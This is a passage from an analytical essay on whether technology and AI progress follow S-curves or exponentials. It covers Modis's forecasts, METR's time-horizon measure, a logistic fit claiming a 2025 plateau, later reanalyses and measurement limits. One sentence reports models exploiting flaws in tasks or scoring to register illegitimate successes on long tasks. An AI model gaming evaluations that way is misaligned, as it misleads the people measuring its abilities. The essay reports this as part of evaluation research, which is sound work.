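The maximum is the weak part of the argument, because Modis estimated it and every percentage depends on it. Americans have since pumped more oil than his curve projected for all time. He fitted two curves to world population. The one based on data since 1900 levels off below 10 billion people, while the one based on data since the time of Christ levels off at 1.75 trillion. On the higher curve, the 6 billion people alive in 2000 were 0.3% of the maximum, yet their impact was serious. Modis did not dismiss the higher figure, because Marchetti had calculated that the Earth could support a trillion people.

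Some of his other arguments do not depend on S-curves. He expected computing power to fall at least 25 orders of magnitude short of Kurzweil's highest figure, mostly because people would stop wanting more of it, as they had stopped wanting faster cars. So far, demand has kept growing. He also thought that people would refuse to give intelligent machines the power to overtake them, or would build in safeguards, though the second option depends on people knowing how to build them.

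### Modis's dated forecasts

The 2012 chapter also contains forecasts that can be checked.

| Forecast | Outcome |
|---|---|
| AIDS levels off at 2.3% of American deaths in the late 1990s (fitted to data up to 1988) | Peaked at about 2% around 1995 |
| Internet use levels off at 72% of Americans and not much above 67% of people in the EU | Above 90% in both |
| Internet use elsewhere reaches a ceiling of 33% within ten years | Passed 33% in the mid-2010s and is now about 70% |
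| American economic growth slows progressively from 2013 | 2.4% a year from 2012 to 2024, up from 1.8% from 2000 to 2012 |
| Transistors per chip grow at most eightfold and level off by the late 2020s | Up 15-fold on Nvidia's largest single chip from 2012 to 2024 |
| New versions of Windows replace each other faster and faster | Windows 10 lasted more than six years, longer than any earlier version |

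The AIDS forecast was a success, made when many people feared that deaths would keep growing exponentially. By 1988 the disease already caused nearly 1% of American deaths, so the data covered almost half of the rise. The forecast was also partly lucky, since Modis found when he updated the curve ten years later that some of the original figures had changed by up to 80%.

The internet forecast was much worse. Modis had first announced the end of the "Internet rush" in 2005, when about a billion people were online. By 2015 there were about three billion. He expected another period of growth, but only after a decade-long lull, which never came.

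### How he scored the arrival of AI

In 2002 Modis fitted a logistic curve to a list of turning points in history, which predicted the next one around 2033. In *Forecasting the Growth of Complexity and Change* (2020), he pointed out that an exponential curve fitted to the same list would have predicted three new turning points by 2020, and none had appeared. He took this as confirmation that the idea of a singularity was unnecessary. In *Links between Entropy, Complexity, and the Technological Singularity* (2024), first published in 2022, he counted five missing turning points and kept his conclusion that change would soon slow down.

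The missing events are good evidence against that exponential curve, which reached infinity in the early 2020s, two decades before Kurzweil's date. But they only weakly support the logistic curve, because any forecast of slower change would also have been consistent with their absence.

Modis had suggested that AI might be part of the 2033 turning point. In *Complexity in the Wake of Artificial Intelligence* (2025), he dated AI's emergence to 2023 and acknowledged that it had come ten years early. He refitted the curve, moved the next turning point to about 2050, and wrote that AI seemed to reinforce his view that change was at its peak.

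But the peak had moved from the 1990s on the old curve, at about the time of the internet, to a point between the internet and AI on the new one, closer to AI. By Modis's dates, the turning point of nuclear energy and the transistor came 45 years before that of the internet, which came only 28 years before that of AI, so his data do not yet show a slowdown.

### Four claims about S-curves

The argument that progress must soon level off combines four claims: growth must end somewhere, it has already begun to slow, the ceiling is near, and the curve shows when growth will end. Evidence for one claim is often weak evidence for the others.

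Almost nobody in this debate denies that growth must end somewhere. In *There Will Be No Singularity* (2011), Modis wrote that every exponential curve of a real growth process is part of some logistic curve. Kurzweil largely agreed, as does Smil, whose book *Growth* (2019) describes the growth of organisms, machines, cities and economies, often with S-curves. Smil can consistently reject Marchetti's energy forecasts, because an S-curve can describe past growth without reliably predicting future growth. Another century of growth would not contradict the claim that growth must end, so the forecasting record cannot test that claim, and the claim cannot be used to predict the next ten years.

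Forecasters who fitted S-curves were often right about whether growth had begun to slow, which they could judge from existing data. The growth of air traffic, for example, had slowed by the 1980s. The number of transistors on Nvidia's largest chips has doubled about every three years since 2012, compared with every two years in the classic version of Moore's law. But growth can continue for a long time after it starts to slow, as it did in air traffic, or speed up again, as it did in American car ownership after the 1930s.

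Forecasts that a ceiling is near have a poor record. Car fleets, air traffic and internet use all grew far past their fitted ceilings, partly because curves fitted to early data tend to underestimate the ceiling. The forecasts for Italian gas pipelines and American AIDS deaths did well, but they were made when growth was already about halfway to its ceiling.

Forecasts of timing can fail even when the ceiling is known, because the forecaster has to assume the speed of substitution will stay the same. That assumption roughly held for diesel locomotives, but not for steamships or natural gas.

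### From market share to performance

Marchetti had moved from market shares to amounts, such as the number of cars, whose ceilings he had to estimate. Kurzweil and Modis were arguing about technical performance, such as the speed of computers. For performance, the ceiling is usually unknown, and the choice of unit can determine whether one appears to exist.

Suppose a machine's failure rate halves every year.

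| Year | Tasks it fails | Tasks it completes | Average number of tasks per failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 16% | 84% | 6 |
| 1 | 8% | 92% | 12.5 |
| 2 | 4% | 96% | 25 |
| 3 | 2% | 98% | 50 |
| 4 | 1% | 99% | 100 |

The percentage of completed tasks looks like the top of an S-curve, because it cannot go above 100%. The same machine's number of tasks per failure doubles every year and has no upper limit. Which measure matters depends on how the machine is used. Someone who needs a single task done will hardly notice the improvement from 98% to 99%, but for someone who needs a hundred tasks in a row to succeed, it raises the chance of success from 13% to 37%.

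Physics limits some kinds of performance, such as the efficiency of engines. The number of calculations a dollar can buy must eventually reach a limit too, but not such a simple one.

To support his view that change will slow down, Modis cited a 2011 article by Christopher Magee of MIT and Devezas, the latter of whom had tried to repair the energy forecasts. But Magee's measurements of technical performance show little sign of saturation so far. *Modeling of technological performance trends using design theory* (2016) reports that he and his colleagues found exponential trends in 73 measures of performance across 28 fields of technology. In *Data-Driven Investment Decision-Making* (2018), Benson and Magee give improvement rates from 3.1% to 65% a year, each roughly constant over time. At those rates, performance doubles in about 22 years in the slowest field and just over a year in the fastest.

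These findings are compatible with S-curves in the use of a technology. Benson and Magee proposed that people start adopting a new technology quickly at about the time it performs as well as the old one. They tested this on music and video by comparing how much could be sent per dollar over the internet and by mail on CDs and DVDs. Both cases supported the idea. The internet's share of music distribution cannot exceed 100%, but the amount of music that can be sent per dollar may keep rising long after the internet has replaced CDs.

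Exponential trends in past performance data show that a forecaster cannot assume performance will level off when the number of users does, though they do not prove that performance will keep growing.

### Successive S-curves

*Technological improvement rate estimates for all technologies* (2020) explains that long-term improvement rates are measured from the record-breaking performance in a whole field, not from individual products. Each product can therefore reach its limit while the record keeps rising, as long as something better replaces it.

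The next table shows four technologies, A to D, that all follow logistic curves with a k of 0.5 per year. Each after A has a ceiling ten times as high as the one before and reaches its inflection point ten years later.

| Year | A | B | C | D | Record without D | Record with D |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 5 | 0.7 | 0 | 0 | 5 | 5 |
| 20 | 9.9 | 50 | 6.7 | 0.5 | 50 | 50 |
| 30 | 10 | 99 | 500 | 67 | 500 | 500 |
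| 40 | 10 | 100 | 993 | 5,000 | 993 | 5,000 |

The record rises tenfold every decade up to year 30, although A and B have stopped improving by then. In the following decade it rises tenfold again if D exists, but only doubles if D does not. In year 30 the record is the same in both cases, because D is still much worse than C. A forecaster who wants to know whether the trend will continue has to look at the technologies under development, and even then has to guess how much they can improve.

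Computing has had several such successions. *What Next?* divides the history of computing power per dollar into three growth curves, with a doubling time of seven years before transistors, 2.3 years with separate electronic components, and one year from 1985 with chips that held very many components. The industry found ways around each barrier, but *What Next?* also warns that exponential growth cannot go on forever.

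Kurzweil relied on this kind of succession and expected new S-curves to replace old ones indefinitely. Modis replied that a series of small S-curves forms a larger S-curve, which also levels off. The discovery of the stable chemical elements, for example, came in four waves over about three centuries and had to end because the number of stable elements is limited.

Modis thought a forecaster could use how long each small curve lasts to work out how far the larger one had progressed. In his model, the small curves last longest around the middle of the large one and are shorter towards both ends. His example was a worker who loads computers onto trucks and notices that the product names change three times as often as they used to. From this, Modis inferred that the technology was about 87% exhausted.

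But his own table gives the same product lifetime for a technology that has reached only 13% of its potential. Short lifetimes can occur at either end of the curve, so the worker would need to know that the middle had already passed. Kurzweil took faster product turnover as a sign of acceleration, while Modis took it as a sign of exhaustion. Modis's forecast for Windows provides a test of the method. He assumed that Windows XP, the longest-lived version at the time, marked the middle, and estimated that the technology would be between 69% and 80% exhausted by 2012. Windows 10 later lasted longer than XP.

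Technologies can also improve together instead of replacing each other. *Are AI Capabilities Increasing Exponentially?* (2026) analyzes a model in which overall performance is the product of several S-curves. If each component has the same k and has reached a fraction f of its own ceiling, then

growth rate of overall performance = the sum of k(1 − f) over all components

With ten components, growth starts at a rate of almost 10k and falls by k each time one of them reaches its ceiling. Once all ten have reached theirs, growth stops. The paper concludes that, if the model is accurate, only new breakthroughs can keep growth exponential. A breakthrough would add an eleventh component to the equation, and the first ten curves don't show whether one is coming.

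## Logistic fits to AI capability data

The model that multiplies several S-curves comes from a February 2026 paper. The paper fitted logistic curves to METR's time horizon, a widely cited measure of AI progress, and concluded that the fastest growth was already over. New measurements tested that conclusion within weeks.

### METR's time horizon

Most AI tests report the percentage of tasks a model gets right, which cannot go above 100%. METR, a nonprofit in Berkeley that evaluates AI models, uses a measure with no such limit. Thomas Kwa and colleagues at METR introduced it in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025). It works as follows:

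1. Skilled professionals attempt a set of tasks, mostly in software, and METR averages the times of those who succeed.
2. An AI model attempts the same tasks, several times each.
3. METR fits a curve that gives the model's chance of success at each task length.
4. The length at which that chance is one half is the model's 50% time horizon.

The curve in step 3 is logistic:

log-odds of success = β(ln h − ln t)

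Here t is the time a task takes a human, h is the time horizon, and β is how sharply success falls as tasks get longer. GPT-5, which OpenAI released in August 2025, had a 50% horizon of 2 hours 17 minutes and an 80% horizon of 25 minutes, according to METR figures that tdo (2025) quotes in *tdko's Shortform*. These two horizons imply a β of about 0.8. The curve describes a single model and does not depend on how fast later models improve.

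A two-hour horizon refers to how long tasks take people, not how long a model can work alone. Models usually finish several times faster than people do, as METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains. A model's chance of success on a particular two-hour task can also be far from 50%. Of the tasks that take people between 90 minutes and 3 hours, GPT-5 solved about a third every time and failed another third every time.

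Kwa and colleagues plotted the logarithm of each leading model's horizon against its release date and fitted a straight line. The horizon had doubled about every seven months since 2019, and perhaps faster since 2024. If the trend continued, within five years AI could do many software tasks that take people a month.

They also tried a logistic curve, which put the inflection point far in the future. METR still considers a logistic curve a poor choice because growth has shown no sign of slowing and small changes in early data can greatly change the fitted ceiling.

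### An inflection point in June 2025

In *Are AI Capabilities Increasing Exponentially?*, Haosen Ge, Hamsa Bastani and Osbert Bastani of the University of Pennsylvania used METR's data and got the opposite result. They fitted a logistic curve to the 15 models that METR labeled state of the art, from GPT-2 in February 2019 to GPT-5.1-Codex-Max in November 2025. The curve's inflection point fell on 6 June 2025, eight months before they published.

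The logistic curve also had a smaller mean squared error than METR's exponential, 27 compared with 340. Horizons were measured in minutes, so the typical error was about 5 minutes for the logistic curve and 18 minutes for the exponential.

Ge and colleagues measured both errors in-sample, on the same 15 models they used to fit the curves. A logistic curve has three adjustable numbers and an exponential has two, so the logistic can fit past data more closely whether or not it predicts future data.

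The choice of scale matters more. METR fitted its line to the logarithm of the horizon, so a 10% error counts the same for every model. Ge and colleagues fitted their curve to the horizon in minutes and compared the two curves on that scale, where a 10% error on GPT-5's 137 minutes counts more than a thousand times as much as a 10% error on GPT-4's 4 minutes. This favored their logistic curve, which was fitted to minimize squared error in minutes, over METR's exponential, which was not. An exponential fitted to METR's published horizons in minutes has a mean squared error of roughly 90, so most of the gap between 27 and 340 comes from the scale rather than the shape of the curve. Ge and colleagues acknowledged that the comparison was unfair.

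The paper does not give a ceiling, but one can be calculated from the inflection point, where a logistic curve is at half its ceiling. METR's estimates were 1 hour 32 minutes for OpenAI's o3, released in April 2025, and 1 hour 50 minutes for xAI's Grok 4, released in July. The curve must have been at about that level at its inflection point in June, so its ceiling was between 3 and 3.7 hours.

A logistic curve with a ceiling of 3.4 hours and a growth rate k of 2.9 a year reproduces the published error almost exactly. That curve puts GPT-4's horizon at about 20 seconds instead of 4 minutes, and GPT-2's at well under a millisecond instead of METR's figure of about two seconds. These misses barely affect the fit because they are tiny when measured in minutes. In effect, Ge and colleagues fitted their curve to about a year and a half of progress.

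### Base models and reasoning

Their second model separates two technologies. One is the base model, which learns from huge amounts of text. The other is reasoning, in which a model works through a problem in writing before it answers. OpenAI's o1-preview introduced this kind of training in September 2024. The horizon is then

h = γ₁ · b(d) · (1 + γ₂ · r(d))

where d is the release date, b and r are logistic curves for the base model and for reasoning, and γ₁ and γ₂ set their weights. For models without reasoning, the last term is zero.

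Ge and colleagues put the base curve's inflection point in November 2024 and the reasoning curve's in June 2026. Their combined forecast stayed close to METR's exponential until about July 2026 and then flattened. When they replaced the model's logistic curves with exponential ones, its error rose from 204 to 2,875. But even 204 is more than seven times the error of the single logistic curve, so the paper's own measure does not support the more detailed explanation.

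In a later paper, *Estimating No-CoT Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, Ward, Gould and Woodruff measured the length of tasks that models can complete without writing out any reasoning. That length has doubled roughly every year, which is hard to reconcile with the supposed plateau in base models. This growth is slower than METR's overall trend, which supports the idea that written reasoning added a lot.

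### What happened next

| Model | METR added its estimate | 50% horizon | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | December 2025 | 4.8 hours | 1.8 to 20 hours |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | About 12 hours | 5.3 to 66 hours |
| Claude Mythos Preview | May 2026 | At least 16 hours | 8.5 to 55 hours |

All three models come from Anthropic. When the paper appeared on 9 February, METR's estimate for the first was above the implied ceiling, though its interval extended below it. On 20 February METR added Opus 4.6, and its entire interval was above the ceiling. The estimate for Mythos Preview was more than four times the ceiling.

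METR had changed its tests in the meantime, so the old and new horizons are not strictly comparable. METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) added longer tasks, removed flawed ones and warned that the trend was somewhat sensitive to the mix of tasks. But the bottom of the interval for Mythos Preview is 2.3 times the ceiling, so the new tests would have had to inflate horizons by at least that factor to explain the gap.

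The shortage of long tasks is a bigger reason for caution. The revised set had only 31 tasks of eight hours or more, and METR had timed people on just five of them and used estimates for the rest. Metavert's *METR Benchmarking* adds that in one METR report, reviewers judged at least 16% of the apparent successes on these long tasks illegitimate because the model had exploited a flaw in the task or its scoring. METR calls any figure above 16 hours unreliable. The exact horizon of Mythos Preview is therefore unknown, but it was well above 3.7 hours.

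METR's original exponential was also far too low. For April 2026, when Anthropic announced Mythos Preview, a seven-month doubling time gives a horizon of roughly 3.5 to 4 hours, close to the logistic curve's figure of about 3.2. A faster exponential, doubling every four months from the level of Opus 4.5, gives about 10 hours, which is within the interval for Mythos Preview.

In *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, Cotra (2026) describes the same mistake from the other side of the debate. In January 2026 she extrapolated the long-run trend to just under 20 hours by the end of the year, and raised her forecast to 24 hours in case growth had sped up. By early March, after the estimate for Opus 4.6, she thought that forecast was much too conservative.

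Ge and colleagues said that they wanted "to highlight the fragility of existing forecasts", not to offer a rigorous forecast of their own, and they called continued exponential growth plausible. The failure therefore proves less about their work than it otherwise would. Later figures also showed that forecasts from these data were fragile, although the error was in the other direction. But their conclusion went beyond the disclaimer by describing progress as plateauing or possibly linear. For a machine learning conference that summer, they dropped the question mark from the title and called the paper *Position: AI Capabilities Are Not Increasing Exponentially*.

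### Several curves through the same points

The statistician Jonas Moss reanalyzed METR's revised data in *METR's data can't distinguish between trajectories* (2026). He used item response theory, a method from educational testing that estimates each student's ability and each question's difficulty together. Here the students are AI models and the questions are METR's tasks. He then modeled the growth of ability over time with four different curves.

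All four fitted the past about equally well. The table gives the average date at which each reaches two very long horizons. Some forecasters associate the second, 125 years of human work, with AI that can fully automate programming.

| Growth of the horizon | One month | 125 years |
|---|---|---|
| Exponential | September 2028 | July 2032 |
| Faster than exponential (power law) | January 2028 | June 2030 |
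| Faster than exponential (quadratic) | November 2027 | December 2029 |
| Levelling off | Almost never | Almost never |

Moss found no sign of a slowdown in the data. When he allowed growth to be either slower or faster than exponential, the best fit was faster. But a curve with a ceiling fitted as well as the others because its bend could fall after the last data point. He also tried a curve that reaches infinity on a particular date, but he could not estimate that date from the data.

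Kwa replied that METR has data back to 2019, and that he would expect an exponential or something slightly faster to fit the whole period best. Moss added the older models and still could not distinguish between the curves.

Moss also argued that METR's 80% horizons were about ten times too long, because tasks of the same length vary widely in difficulty. This criticism held up less well. METR's statisticians answered that their method already allowed for much of that variation, and Moss withdrew his description of what METR calculates. Alexander Barry, who had built a similar model for METR, got 80% horizons about twice as long as METR's.

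Nguyen and Fithian (October 2026) made a more fundamental criticism in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*. They tested METR's assumption that difficulty for AI rises steadily with the logarithm of the time a task takes humans. Using 228 tasks and 26 models, they found that it does rise fairly steadily, except between 2 and 30 minutes, where it hardly rises at all. A model can therefore go from a 3-minute horizon to a 30-minute one with little improvement but needs much more to go from 30 minutes to 5 hours, even though the two steps are the same size on METR's graph.

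This mainly affects models from the GPT-4 period. Nguyen and Fithian did not challenge the exponential trend, and when they plotted their ability estimates directly, the result was almost identical to METR's graph.

Their finding matters more for tasks beyond the present range of about 30 hours. Suppose ability rises steadily, and at first each year's gain multiplies the horizon by ten. If difficulty then starts to rise twice as fast with the logarithm of task length, the same gain multiplies the horizon by only 3.2. Growth in the horizon would slow even though the models were improving as fast as before. If difficulty instead barely rose over some range of task lengths, a small improvement in ability would lengthen the horizon greatly. Someone fitting a logistic curve to horizons alone could not tell a steeper rise in difficulty from a real slowdown in the models' improvement.

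*Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) is the latest check, published at the end of November. It treats the human task times as uncertain instead of exact. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis, but a consistent error in the human task times could make every horizon 2.3 times too long or too short. The doubling time itself could be wrong if METR gave its hardest tasks to its strongest people, a possible bias that remains untested.

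### Alexander's reply

The blogger Scott Alexander responded to the S-curve argument in *The Sigmoids Won't Save You* (a sigmoid is an S-curve), published on Astral Codex Ten in May 2026. He agreed that every exponential must end, but pointed out that it need not end when someone is analyzing it. He gave three examples of people who expected a trend to flatten sooner than it did: the United Nations on falling birth rates, official energy forecasters on solar power, and Ge and colleagues on AI.

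Alexander chose these examples because the forecasts failed, so they cannot show how often such forecasts fail. Other trends did flatten, including one he mentions himself, the airspeed record, which rose through several generations of engines and then stopped at about 3,500 kilometers per hour. Nuclear power's growth also stalled soon after forecasters extrapolated it.

His more original point is about what to expect when nobody understands what drives a trend. He proposed Lindy's Law, a rule of thumb that a process will last about as long again as it has lasted already. The reasoning is that an observer probably arrives at an ordinary moment in a trend's life, neither at the very start nor at the very end. If every moment is equally likely, and the trend is T years old, then

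chance that it ends within t more years = t/(t + T)

Alexander dated the AI trend from 2019, so T is 7. The trend has a 2/9 (22%) chance of ending within two years and an even chance of lasting at least seven more.

The estimate depends heavily on the starting date. Alexander wrote that a trend's age should be counted from the last time it changed shape, and several analyses date such a change to early 2024, when growth became about twice as fast. By that count the trend was a little over two years old, and the rule gives a nearly 50% chance that the present pace ends within two more years. The 22% figure applies only to the chance that AI stops improving at roughly its long-run rate in that time.

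The rule can be tested on energy sources. By 1974 natural gas had been gaining share of the world energy market for about 75 years. Under the rule, it had a 12% chance of stopping within a decade, and its share did roughly level off in that time. In 1975 nuclear power had been a commercial technology for 19 years, so it had an even chance of growing until at least 1994, but its share of world energy stopped rising around 1986. Solar power had grown fast for ten years by 2010 and has kept growing fast in the fifteen years since.

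These outcomes are at most weak evidence against the rule, because its predictions are so wide. For a trend that is seven years old, its 90% range for the remaining life runs from about four months to 133 years. The rule undermines a confident claim that AI progress is about to stop, if the only evidence is that growth follows S-curves, and equally a confident claim that the trend will last another decade. Alexander accepted that a good understanding of the causes, such as how fast companies can build data centers, would be better than the rule.

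### How a test creates its own S-curve

Scores on a single test usually follow an S-curve even when the models' abilities do not. Suppose a test has tasks that take people from one minute to 17 hours, with lengths spread evenly on a logarithmic scale. Each time a task's length doubles, a model's odds of solving it fall by 45%. If the best model's time horizon keeps doubling every four months, its score on the test will still follow an S-curve.

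| Year | Time horizon | Score on the test |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 4 seconds | 1% |
| 1 | 30 seconds | 7% |
| 2 | 4 minutes | 24% |
| 3 | 32 minutes | 50% |
| 4 | 4.3 hours | 76% |
| 5 | 34 hours | 93% |
| 6 | 11 days | 99% |

The scores form a symmetrical S-curve with an inflection point in year 3. A forecaster could fit the curve almost perfectly and even get the ceiling right, but that ceiling is set by the test and doesn't show a limit on capability. The horizon grows eightfold every year, including the last, when the score gains only six points.

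The time horizon avoids this problem only while the test still contains enough tasks that the best models fail. In year 5 of the example, the estimate would rest on a handful of failures, some of which might come from faulty tasks. METR reached roughly this point in early 2026. Its upper limit for Opus 4.6 was more than five times its central estimate, and for Mythos Preview it could report little more than "at least 16 hours". If METR had kept testing stronger models on the same tasks and someone had plotted each as 16 hours, the graph would have levelled off only because the test lacked harder tasks.

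Making harder tasks is slow and expensive. A commenter on *You're gonna need a bigger boat (benchmark), METR* said that METR spent several researcher-years on the human times for its original tasks. The commenter expected the cost to rise exponentially with task length. They also expected the results to become less meaningful, because few jobs longer than 16 hours are self-contained. By October 2026, METR's table still had no horizons for several models newer than Mythos Preview.

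### The Epoch Capabilities Index

Another way around a test's maximum score is to combine many tests. The research group Epoch AI does this in its Epoch Capabilities Index, which uses item response theory to put results from easy and hard tests on one scale. As models reach the maximum scores on older tests, harder tests track further progress, much as a new technology extends a performance record after an older one reaches its limit.

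The index shows no plateau so far. *METR Time Horizons: Now 10x/Year* points out that the index began rising about twice as fast in early 2024, around when METR's trend steepened.

The same article had predicted that growth would slow in 2026 or 2027. The prediction was based on costs rather than a fitted curve. Companies had been rapidly increasing their spending on reinforcement learning (training by trial and error) from a low base, and they could not keep up that pace once it made up a large part of their computing budget. The forecast period has a year left.

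So far, progress at Anthropic seems to have sped up instead. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) used the company's internal data. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports METR's main result, that Anthropic's models have advanced on the index at about twice their earlier rate since October 2025, with an uncertainty range of 1.3 to 3 times. METR attributed most of the increase to AI doing AI research, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, so outsiders cannot check that explanation.

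The index has its own weakness for S-curve arguments, which is that a point on it does not correspond to a fixed amount of work or time. A straight line on the index means steady progress relative to the tests, but stretching or compressing the upper part of the scale would make the same data curve up or down. Forecasters can use the index to detect that progress has sped up compared with earlier years, but not to estimate a ceiling.

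Converting the index into a time horizon is also risky. Anthropic's version of the index rose by about 8 points between Opus 4.6 and Mythos Preview, two months apart. Forecasting AI Futures' *Over Eight Months of Progress in Two* used that jump to estimate a time horizon of 87 hours for Mythos Preview, which is above the 55-hour upper end of the interval METR published a month later.

### What the exponential leaves open

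METR's trend covers tasks with clear instructions and answers that a computer can check. Companies can train models directly on such tasks, so progress on them may be unusually fast. In November 2026, METR published *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), which reports new results that include much longer and more open-ended work.

*METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (Newsroom America, 2026) reports that exponential growth continued on checkable tasks. But when models designed new AI evaluations, METR's staff considered none of the designs useful, and models were worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. The models' evaluation designs had improved, from "clearly below the bar" a year earlier to "borderline above the bar" for newer models such as Opus 5.5. These ratings are too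 coarse to show whether the improvement is exponential.

Epoch AI found a similar gap when it gave six models real tasks from its own staff (Hong 2026, *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*). None of the models met the standard Epoch expects of an employee, including the two with the highest scores on Epoch's index.

In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, the writer Ramez Naam (2026) criticized the exponential forecasts by comparing them with figures that OpenAI and Google had released about work inside the companies. He estimated from the index that the best models should have had an 80% horizon of 26.7 hours on METR's scale by September 2026. The companies' figures implied horizons on real work of about 12 minutes at OpenAI and 9 minutes at Google. OpenAI's figure also grew much more slowly between June and October than the extrapolations had predicted.

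Part of that gap comes from the comparison, because the 26.7 hours is a conversion from the index, which had already overshot for Mythos Preview, and some requests from employees may be impossible for anyone to complete as written. Four months is also a short time in which to measure growth. Still, a difference of more than a hundredfold is too large to dismiss as noise, and METR expects horizons to vary by several orders of magnitude between kinds of work. A forecaster who extends METR's line to a one-month horizon has forecast only the length of well-specified software tasks that a model completes half the time. The slope of the line does not help to estimate how much of a programmer's or a researcher's job that covers.
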